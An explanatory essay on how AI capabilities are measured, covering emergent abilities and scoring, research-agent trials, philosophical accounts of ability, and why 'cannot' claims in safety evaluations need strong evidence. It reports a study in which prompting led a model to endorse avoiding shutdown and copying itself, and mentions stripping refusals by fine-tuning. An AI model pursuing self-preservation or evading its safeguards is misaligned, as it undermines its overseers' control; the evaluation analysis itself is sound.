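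*METR introduces a new metric*, from The Decoder, describes a measure with no pass mark. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a language model as quickly as possible, and METR estimated that humans spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run and calculated an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which the AI and a human would achieve the same improvement. The estimates ranged from $0 to $3,300. This measure gives credit for partial improvements and is useful for deciding whether to spend the next thousand dollars on a model or a researcher. However, it is sensitive to uncertain inputs, particularly the cost of human work, which METR based on interviews with two contributors and on an AI model's estimates.

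### Single tokens and whole answers

METR has to decide what counts as one task as well as what counts as success. It treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could work on them independently. An example of a long task is debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem. Evaluators can also score much smaller units, down to a single token, and the choice of unit caused a well-known dispute about language models.

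In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Some abilities, including arithmetic, seemed to appear suddenly once models passed a certain size. People concerned about safety worried that a dangerous ability might also appear without warning.

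Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, suggested that many of these jumps came from the scoring. Suppose a model gets each token right with probability p, and an answer has L tokens. If the tokens are independent, the whole answer is right with probability

p^L.

For an answer of 20 tokens, this gives:

| Chance that each token is right | Chance that the whole answer is right | Average number of wrong tokens |
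|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.000001 | 10 |
| 0.80 | 0.01 | 4 |
| 0.90 | 0.12 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 0.36 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.2 |

If an evaluator scored only whole answers, a series of models that improved steadily from p = 0.50 to 0.90 would seem to have learned very little, and the next improvement, from 0.90 to 0.99, would look like a breakthrough. Small tests make the jump look sharper. A model with p = 0.7 gets fewer than one answer in a thousand right, so it will usually score zero on a test of 100 questions, and an evaluator may conclude that it lacks the ability altogether.

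Schaeffer and colleagues tested four models in OpenAI's GPT-3 family, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. When only an exact answer counted, performance on the longer answers rose suddenly with model size. When they scored the same outputs by how many tokens someone would have to change, add or delete to correct them, performance improved smoothly. They also ran more test questions and found that even the smallest model gave exact answers more often than chance would predict.

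They then looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. Over 92% of the emergent abilities others had identified there appeared under only two scoring methods. One was exact match, and the other was a multiple-choice rule that gives credit only if the model assigns the correct option the highest probability. If emergence were a property of the models, it should have appeared under other reasonable scores too. The researchers also produced apparent jumps in image networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a harsh enough score.

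The formula is only an approximation, as Schaeffer and colleagues admit, because tokens are not independent. The exact-match score is still correct. Both scores accurately describe the same outputs, just as counting neighbouring pairs and counting all pairs were both correct for the sorting arrays. An answer with one wrong digit is useless to someone who needs a sum, so for that person the model does become useful quite suddenly. Anyone who wants advance warning can track accuracy on individual tokens, then use p and L to estimate when whole answers will start to be right.

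One reply is that some changes are sudden even when the answer is short. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) discusses work by Power and others on a network that learned division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. The network's accuracy on new problems went from trivial to perfect fairly abruptly, long after it had mastered the problems it was trained on. Each answer is a single symbol, so L is 1 and the formula can't explain the jump. But this change happened during the training of one network, while the original claims were about differences between small and large models.

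Later work has also found jumps that remain when the score is changed. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that continuous scores smooth out some of the jumps, but that models differing only in their random starting point can fall into two groups, one that has learned the task and one that hasn't. The average over many such models may rise gradually with size while each model either has the ability or lacks it. The survey also describes large-scale reorganisations inside networks. So the choice of score probably explains much of the arithmetic evidence, but not every sudden improvement.

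Long tasks don't follow the same formula with minutes of work in place of tokens. If a model had the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute's worth of human work, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon, because log 0.8 / log 0.5 is about 0.32. For Claude Opus 4.5 that would be 93 minutes, but METR estimated 27. The most likely reason for the gap is that tasks of the same length differ a great deal in how hard they are for a model. GPT-5's results also suggest this, since it always solved a third of the tasks and never solved another third.

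### Research projects

A research project is much larger than any task in METR's original tests. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when the data received by a model that works with tables has changed from the data it is used to. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to write a paper on each question. The original papers' authors then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

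The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. But the researchers fixed a bug in the harness, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable draft. When the researchers surveyed their collaborators before the experiment, nine of the eleven who answered a question about errors expected the agents to get stuck on ones they couldn't resolve.

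Yet the original authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. But the agents abandoned these ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data, and then wrote papers about the negative results. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. The agents' AI reviewers criticised many of the same weaknesses, but the agents added caveats instead of designing better experiments. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

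Nearly every part that somebody could check separately succeeded here. The code ran, and the agents made sure that every result was reproducible. They went wrong in choosing which experiments to run and when to start again, and an evaluator who scored each experiment by whether it ran correctly would have missed that. This differs from the p^L calculation, in which a long answer fails because one token is wrong. An agent could improve its coding from 99% to 100% reliability and still produce the same rejected paper.

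The success criterion also mattered. Kirgis and colleagues mention an earlier system, AI Scientist-v2. Its developers submitted three papers to a workshop for blind review, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. By that standard, an AI system had already written an acceptable research paper in 2025. But workshops are easier to get into than main conferences, and peer review is noisy: when NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Developers can also submit many papers and report only the successes. Original authors know the question much better than ordinary reviewers do, but they may favour their own approach, and in Kirgis and colleagues' study they knew that an AI had written the papers.

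Two papers are also a very small sample, and some of the researchers were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. They disclosed this and repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's harness. That agent found a more realistic dataset but otherwise failed in similar ways, and it spent its whole budget in just over two days. The AI reviewers' rejections support the verdict a little, although those reviewers might have rejected any paper.

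Such models can still help researchers. METR investigated Anthropic's research in 2026 and found that Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with AI responsible for most of the acceleration by October 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that much of this came from people using models as assistants. A researcher who chooses the experiments and leaves the engineering to a model supplies what the agents in the two projects lacked. The results are compatible because METR judged people and models together, while Kirgis and colleagues judged agents that had to make the research decisions themselves.

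### Supplying the earlier steps

When a model fails a task with several steps, we can ask whether it lacks the ability in question or only went wrong earlier. Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026), in *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, separate these possibilities for models that take images and video as well as text. They divided ten tasks into 46 smaller ones and recorded which of them depend on which others. They then tested 12 models on each step under three conditions:

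- Natural capability is how often the model succeeds with no help.
- Intrinsic capability is how often it succeeds when the prompt contains the correct answers to the steps before.
- Resilience capability is how often it succeeds when the prompt contains wrong answers to those steps.

Suppose a model has to add up the dice in a photograph. If it gets the total wrong from the photograph alone but right when we tell it what each die shows, its problem was reading the dice. If it still gets the total wrong, it probably can't add them. If we tell it that a four is a two, it can reach the right total only by using the value in the photograph instead of the one in the prompt. A model that uses the false value will get the wrong total even if it adds perfectly, so low resilience to false information in the prompt is not evidence of poor addition.

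On steps that require reasoning, which Hu and colleagues call cognitive, the models had an average natural capability of 0.41, the lowest of the four categories. When the models were given correct answers to the earlier steps, this rose to 0.72, second only to perception at 0.80. About 54% of the reasoning errors had therefore come from earlier mistakes. Scores improved much less on spatial steps, from 0.56 to 0.67, and on steps about time, from 0.46 to 0.61. A ranking based on unassisted scores would make reasoning look like the models' greatest weakness.

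Wrong answers in the prompt made all 12 models worse at perception and spatial steps, but 10 of the 12 better at reasoning. Even a wrong answer may help by showing the model which questions to consider. If so, some of the gain from correct answers may also come from this hint, and intrinsic capability will overstate how well the model reasons when nobody has divided the problem up for it.

Intrinsic capability also depends on how the researchers divided the task. If they treat reading the dice as a separate step, a model that misreads them can still have a high intrinsic capability for computing the total. If they treat "add up the dice in the photograph" as a single step, the same mistakes lower its intrinsic capability.

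Hu and colleagues did not test research agents, but their method could be applied to them. Researchers could give one agent only the question, a second a good hypothesis and suitable data, and a third a bad hypothesis, to see whether it notices. They would need to choose carefully which step to supply. In the image and video tasks, giving the model the single most helpful answer achieved 84% of the gain from giving it all the answers, but that answer was rarely for the step the model did worst. An agent's most obvious weakness may not matter most either. Both of the original authors complained about the writing, for example, but a clearer account of the same experiments would probably not have changed their decision.

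## Whether a description-relative ability is still a fact about the system

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a set of games with one harness and 99.9% with another, and METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from about 11 hours to over 270. Verdicts that vary this much while the model stays the same may seem to be about the evaluator rather than the model. Whether they are depends partly on what people mean when they say that something "can" do a task.

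### What "can" leaves out

The philosopher David Lewis discussed the word "can" in a 1976 paper about time travel. An ape can't speak Finnish, because of its larynx and nervous system. Lewis could speak it, given his own larynx and nervous system, but he couldn't, given that he had never learned it. Both statements are true because they are relative to different facts. Lewis applied the same idea to Tim, a time traveller who goes back to 1921 to kill his grandfather. Tim has the means and opportunity, so relative to those facts he can kill him, but he can't relative to the fact that his grandfather survived.

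Kratzer's *What ‘must’ and ‘can’ must and can mean* (1977) developed a general theory along these lines. By her first definitions, something must happen in view of certain facts if it follows from them, and can happen if it is compatible with them. In two of her examples, given in Menéndez-Benito's *Special Topics in Linguistics* (2007), John must go to jail in view of the law and must sneeze in view of the state of his nose. "Must" means the same in both, but the "in view of" phrase supplies different facts. People usually leave that phrase out in ordinary conversation.

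Two speakers can therefore seem to disagree when they don't. Suppose one engineer says that a language model can play chess, because a week of extra training would teach it how, and another says that it can't, because nobody has given it that training. If they expect the same response when somebody requests a move today, and the same response after the training, they agree about the model.

Other disputes are only partly of this kind. In *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, the philosophy blog Leiter Reports asked its readers about an article that answered yes. One commenter thought the bar could reasonably be the highest level any human reaches. Another wanted to compare the machine with a human who uses as much energy and space. Both could be right about their own comparisons. A third raised the same objection as Block, that a look-up table could pass the test without being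 intelligent. That disagreement would remain even if everyone specified the test completely, because it is about what intelligence is.

Compatibility with the facts is also too weak a standard for an ability. Garrett (2026), in *Concluding Notes on “The Paradoxes of Time Travel”*, points out that there is no logical contradiction in speaking Finnish without having learned it, so by this standard Lewis could speak Finnish even without training. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) describes two examples from Anthony Kenny that raise a similar problem. A hopeless darts player may hit the bullseye once in a lifetime without having the ability to hit it. And someone drawing a card from a pack can always draw one that is red or black, but can't draw a red one on request or a black one on request.

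The encyclopedia also describes a stricter account, by Jaster (2020), under which someone has an ability if they succeed in a large enough share of the relevant situations in which they intend to. We can write this as

successes in C / attempts in C ≥ r,

where C is the set of relevant situations and r is the required success rate. Take GPT-4's success rates of 97% on lists of 30 letters and 17% on lists of 29. If C contains equal numbers of each, the overall rate is 57%, so GPT-4 can count these lists if r is 50% and can't if r is 90%.

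### An argument for observer-relativity

So far, nobody has to think that an ability depends on anyone's opinion. An argument for that stronger conclusion might go as follows:

1. A claim about competence has no definite answer until somebody has chosen a boundary, a problem space, a grain, a success criterion and a set of conditions.
2. Nothing in the system dictates those choices.
3. So the choices depend on the interests of whoever makes them.
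4. So the verdict reflects those interests and is not a fact about the system.

The first premise seems right, but the second is too strong. For example, we can describe the same circuit as computing either AND or OR, but its wiring rules out other descriptions. A commenter on Leiter Reports argued that nothing in nature separates GPT-4 from GPT-5, or one conversation with GPT-5 from another, and that people supply these divisions. This is plausible for conversations, which can run on the same weights, but less so for GPT-4 and GPT-5, whose weights differ whatever anyone calls them.

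Circumstances narrow the choices further. The philosopher James Van Cleve complained that Lewis's account doesn't settle whether a man threatened by a crocodile can escape, since he can in view of some facts and can't in view of others. Garrett thinks Lewis would have conceded that there is no absolute "can". But the man wants to know whether he can escape from where he is standing, with the crocodile as close as it is. His situation determines which facts matter, just as a company's plans for a model determine which harness and tasks matter to the company.

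Still, people often do have a free choice, and steps 1 to 3 are roughly right in those cases. The argument fails at step 4. Suppose somebody has stolen Jane's bicycle. She can ride a bicycle given her balance and training, but not given what is in her garage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which gives this example, notes that a speaker's interests may determine which of these facts a sentence is about. It adds that one might find it implausible that such interests determine whether Jane has either ability.

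### The comparison with velocity

Velocity makes the problem with step 4 clearer. Suppose a passenger walks towards the front of a train at 1 metre per second while the train moves along the track at 30. Her velocity is 1 metre per second relative to the train and 31 relative to the track. Nothing about the passenger determines which figure to use. Someone would need the first to work out when she will reach the dining car and the second to work out when she will reach the next town. But anyone who says she is moving at 5 metres per second relative to the train is wrong, whatever they want to find out. Velocity therefore meets the conditions in steps 1 to 3 without being a matter of opinion.

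A defender of observer-relativity can reply that velocities are connected by a rule:

velocity relative to track = velocity relative to train + velocity of train.

A rule converts the passenger's velocity in one frame into the velocity in the other, which is a good reason to regard both figures as descriptions of a single motion. No such rule converts Astra's 62.7% into 99.9%, so somebody has to run the test again to find out how Astra does with another harness. The defender could then say that there is no single competence behind the scores.

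Some descriptions of competence are linked. The formula p^L, for example, estimates accuracy on whole answers from accuracy on single tokens. And if "can" means that a model succeeds under at least one permitted set of conditions, permitting more conditions can turn "cannot" into "can" but never the reverse. But the defender is right that neither link is as useful as the rule for velocities, because the first is only an approximation and the second works in only one direction.

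The lack of a rule doesn't make the scores matters of opinion. Sugar dissolves easily in water and hardly at all in cooking oil. We can't calculate the second fact from the first, but that doesn't make solubility depend on the observer, and a chemist can explain both facts by the structure of the molecules. Similarly, Astra's weights, the harness and the games together explain each score, although running them may be the only practical way to find out what it is. The missing rule does show that one score can be a poor guide to another, and that "how competent is Astra?" may have no better answer than a list of scores with their conditions.

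### Two arguments against observer-relativity

If every ability is observer-relative, the observer's abilities are too, which leads to a regress. Suppose a calculator can add only because Anna interprets its display as numbers. Interpreting a display is also an ability, so Anna would have it only because somebody else, say Ben, interprets what she does as reading. Ben's ability to do that would depend on another person, and so on. The series must go on forever, return to somebody who is already in it, or end with a person whose ability doesn't depend on an observer, in which case some abilities are not observer-relative.

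A defender might accept a circle and compare it to money. Banknotes are valuable because everyone relies on everyone else to treat them as valuable. But this works only if people can tell banknotes from other paper, and that ability doesn't seem to come from agreement. Searle, who thought that any computation depends on an observer, avoids the regress by holding that human thoughts have meaning of their own. This is consistent, but it limits his claim to machines, and in particular to tasks that involve symbols, since a robot vacuum cleaner picks up dust whether or not anyone interprets its movements.

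The philosopher William Wimsatt held that we have better reason to think something is real if several independent methods detect it. Suppose three tests each have a 10% chance of wrongly finding an ability that a model lacks. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong only 0.1% of the time. If the tests share a flaw, such as questions that appeared in the model's training data, all three could be wrong as much as 10% of the time.

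By this standard, the evidence that bubble arrays can sort numbers is better than the evidence that they delay gratification. A finished array is sorted under both ways of counting errors, but the arrays backtrack under only one. The evidence that arithmetic abilities emerge suddenly in large models is also weak, because the jumps that seemed to show this mostly disappeared when researchers changed the scoring. Agreement between methods is evidence that a result doesn't depend on the method, but disagreement is harder to interpret because the methods may be measuring different things. For example, Astra's two scores differ although both are correct.

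### Abilities that depend on surroundings

One can also defend the reality of abilities by pointing to a system's internal structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a distinction from Vihvelin (2013) between narrow abilities, which people have because of their internal make-up, and wide abilities, which also depend on their surroundings. Two people who were identical inside, and lived under the same laws of nature, would have the same narrow abilities. People have no such duplicates, but language models often do, because anyone with access to the weights can copy them exactly. If one copy has a narrow ability, the other has it too, regardless of what anyone thinks of them.

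But many abilities that people care about are wide. A similar debate concerns dispositions, such as a glass's tendency to break when struck. McKitrick (2003) argued that some dispositions are extrinsic, meaning that an object can have one while a perfect duplicate of it does not. For example, a key loses the power to open a particular front door when somebody changes the lock, even though the key itself hasn't changed. A language model likewise loses the power to run programs when somebody disconnects it from the computer it was using.

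Park (2017), in *Against Extrinsic Dispositions*, rejects McKitrick's definition and proposes that an object has a disposition if and only if, under a certain condition, it would interact with another object in a certain way. He claims that this definition is simpler and, unlike hers, consistent. If the condition includes the right kind of lock, the key would still open such a lock if it met one, and so would any duplicate. Some of the disagreement may therefore arise because the two sides' descriptions of the ability leave out different facts. After the locksmith changes the lock, "this key can open my front door" is no longer true, but "this key can open locks of this shape" still is.

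*Do Extrinsic Dispositions Need Extrinsic Causal Bases?* (2010) distinguishes the claim that all dispositions are intrinsic from the claim that all their causal bases, the properties that produce the effect, are intrinsic. People often confuse the two. Someone could reject the first claim because of the key example and still hold that the key's shape turns the lock. Astra's power to clear the games with the adapter is not intrinsic to its weights, but the weights contribute a great deal, since GPT-5.6 Sol did much worse with similar memory features.

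In *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), Lewis allowed that when a disc and a viewer produce a response together, we could attribute the disposition to the disc, to the viewer or to the pair, and that in simple cases the choice makes no difference. Similarly, "Astra can play these games with the adapter" and "Astra and the adapter together can play these games" lead us to expect the same results, though the choice between them matters more for deciding who gets the credit.

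An extrinsic ability depends on a system's surroundings, but it need not depend on anyone's opinion of the system. For example, which doors a key can open depends on the locks, not on what anyone thinks about the key. Such an ability is a fact about the system and its surroundings together, so someone can accept that extrinsic abilities exist while denying that abilities are observer-relative.

### Realism and pluralism about intelligence

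Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, ask whether there is one general ability behind the particular abilities discussed so far. They describe two views, with many researchers somewhere in between. Realists hold that intelligence is a single capacity whose workings science can discover, and that we can rank systems by how much of it they have. Pluralists hold that there are many kinds of intelligence with no common measure, each of which makes sense only in its own environment, so ranking different systems is impossible or meaningless.

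A well-known realist proposal comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), who define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments:

Υ(π) = Σ w_μ V_μ^π

Here V_μ^π is how well the agent π does in the environment μ, and w_μ is the weight given to that environment. The ranking of two agents can depend on the weights. Suppose agent A scores 0.9 in one environment and 0.3 in another, while B scores 0.5 and 0.6. With equal weights, A wins by 0.60 to 0.55. If the second environment has 70% of the weight, B wins by 0.57 to 0.48. A realist therefore needs a good reason for choosing particular weights. But an agent that does better in every environment ranks higher under any positive weights.

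Pluralists point to animals such as the desert ant, which finds its way home by tracking how far and in which direction it has walked. This method works well in a desert without landmarks but would work terribly in a forest. Realists reply that ants and people use different methods to solve the same abstract problem, finding a good route under uncertainty. Pluralists answer that the shared problem exists only in the analyst's description, and that ants and people are solving different problems. This comes close to making the task observer-relative, but we can check whether an ant gets home without deciding what problem it is solving.

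Octopuses are a problem for realists, since much of their neural processing happens in their arms and it is unclear what would count as a single intelligent system. A realist can say that the process is what matters, wherever it takes place. Oldenburg and colleagues admit that pluralism has its own difficulty. If every strategy that works in its own environment counts as intelligent, then nearly every surviving species is intelligent, and calling something intelligent gives us no information. They suggest that pluralists look at other properties instead, such as how dangerous or efficient a system is.

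Both sides can explain why larger language models do better at many tasks at once. Realists see this as evidence of progress towards a general capacity, while pluralists say that a bigger collection of text contains useful patterns for more tasks. Stuart Dreyfus, an engineer whom pluralists often cite, compared such claims of progress to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was on its way to the moon. Improvement on many tasks is weak evidence for either view if the training data covers all those tasks. A more informative test would be to train a model further on one subject and see whether it improved at others for which the new data was no direct help.

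Neither realism nor pluralism implies that abilities depend on the observer. Realism, as Oldenburg and colleagues define it, combines two claims, that intelligence is real and that there is only one kind, and they acknowledge that someone can accept one without the other. A pluralist can think that the ant's sense of direction is entirely real. The dispute still affects policy, because realists tend to favour regulating models by their general capability, whereas pluralists would rather regulate particular uses, which is closer to the approach of the EU's AI Act.

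### Why "cannot" needs more evidence than "can"

Rules based on capability need a way to decide whether a model has a dangerous capability. Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, defines capability as what a system can do under a stated evaluation protocol. This makes capability claims precise, but a safety decision usually has to cover many protocols. On Harding and Sharadin's account, a model can do a task if it reliably succeeds under at least one admissible set of conditions. The claim that it cannot do the task is therefore true only if it does not reliably succeed under any admissible set of prompts, tools and budgets.

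One good demonstration is enough to show that a model can do something, but showing that it can't requires evidence about all the admissible conditions, including the ones nobody tried. If there are 1,000 possible set-ups and a model fails with 50 of them, it might still succeed with one of the other 950.

Hoscilowicz gave Alibaba's Qwen3-30B Instruct model scenarios designed to bring out behaviour such as avoiding shutdown or copying itself. When the prompt ended with a short instruction encouraging the model to preserve its ability to act, another model judged that 81.69% of its responses proposed or endorsed such behaviour. When the instruction demanded openness and obedience instead, the figure was 2.82%. The experiment measured what the model wrote, not what it could carry out. But a tester who used only the second instruction might easily have concluded that the model could hardly be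 made to write such plans.

Garrett describes a later account of ability, found in Lewis's notes after his death, on which a person can do something if there is no obstacle to doing it. An obstacle is something that prevents success and would still do so if things were slightly different. By this standard, a failure that disappears when somebody rewords the question doesn't establish an inability, while one that survives many changes is much better evidence. Garrett objects that nobody can sit and stand at the same time, although no obstacle prevents it. The account still seems useful for interpreting failed tests, because the tasks are usually possible.

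Someone also has to decide which conditions are admissible, because almost any model can do almost anything if an expert may dictate every step. For a safety decision, the conditions should probably include whatever a plausible attacker could arrange. A glass packed in styrofoam is still fragile even though it won't break when someone strikes it, and philosophers say that the packaging masks its disposition to break. A filter that blocks requests for cyberattacks similarly masks the model's ability to help with them. If attackers can't get past the filter, then in an ordinary sense the model can't help them. If the weights are public, attackers can often remove a model's refusals by training it further, as Hoscilowicz notes, so the evaluator should test the model with its refusals removed.

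In August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the critical level for cyber capabilities. This meant that the evidence did not establish that Astra couldn't do what that level describes, not that OpenAI had seen Astra do it. OpenAI named Astra its first model at that level on 1 September, but the August statement would have been reasonable even if later tests had been reassuring.

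If the set of admissible test conditions is limited, an evaluator can show fairly convincingly that a weak model lacks an ability. For example, a model that can't do an easy step that every attack requires, despite good tools and expert prompts, is very unlikely to manage a whole attack. This reasoning is less convincing if the attacker can do the easy step for the model. If every imaginable condition were admissible, no finite number of tests could rule out an ability, and a company could say this about any model.

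### Completing a vague claim

"This model cannot carry out cyberattacks" is the kind of claim that a safety report might contain. An evaluator could replace it with something more complete by settling each of the five choices. The details here are invented:

| Choice | What the evaluator settles on |
|---|---|
| System boundary | The model with a simple harness and a tool for running code, but without safety filters |
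| Problem space | 20 simulated company networks, which the model starts outside and may probe in any way it likes |
| Grain | A whole attack, from the first probe to the theft of a marked file |
| Success criterion | At least one theft in 200 attempts, with ten attempts per network |
| Conditions | No human help, and $1,000 of model use per attempt |

The complete claim would be: "With a simple harness, a tool for running code and no safety filters, this model did not steal the marked file in any of 200 unaided attempts on 20 simulated company networks, with $1,000 of model use per attempt." Anyone with the records can check this and get the same answer. But it is much weaker than the original claim, since it covers only one set of conditions.

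Even under those conditions, the model might succeed occasionally. If its true success rate were 1.5% and the attempts were independent, it would still fail all 200 about 5% of the time. Harding and Sharadin's standard for competence requires reliable success, and 1.5% is far too low to meet it. But an attacker who made 100 attempts at that rate would have about a 78% chance of succeeding at least once, and one theft may be enough. To be 95% confident that an attacker making 100 attempts had less than a 5% chance of success, the evaluator would need to see about 5,800 attempts that all failed.
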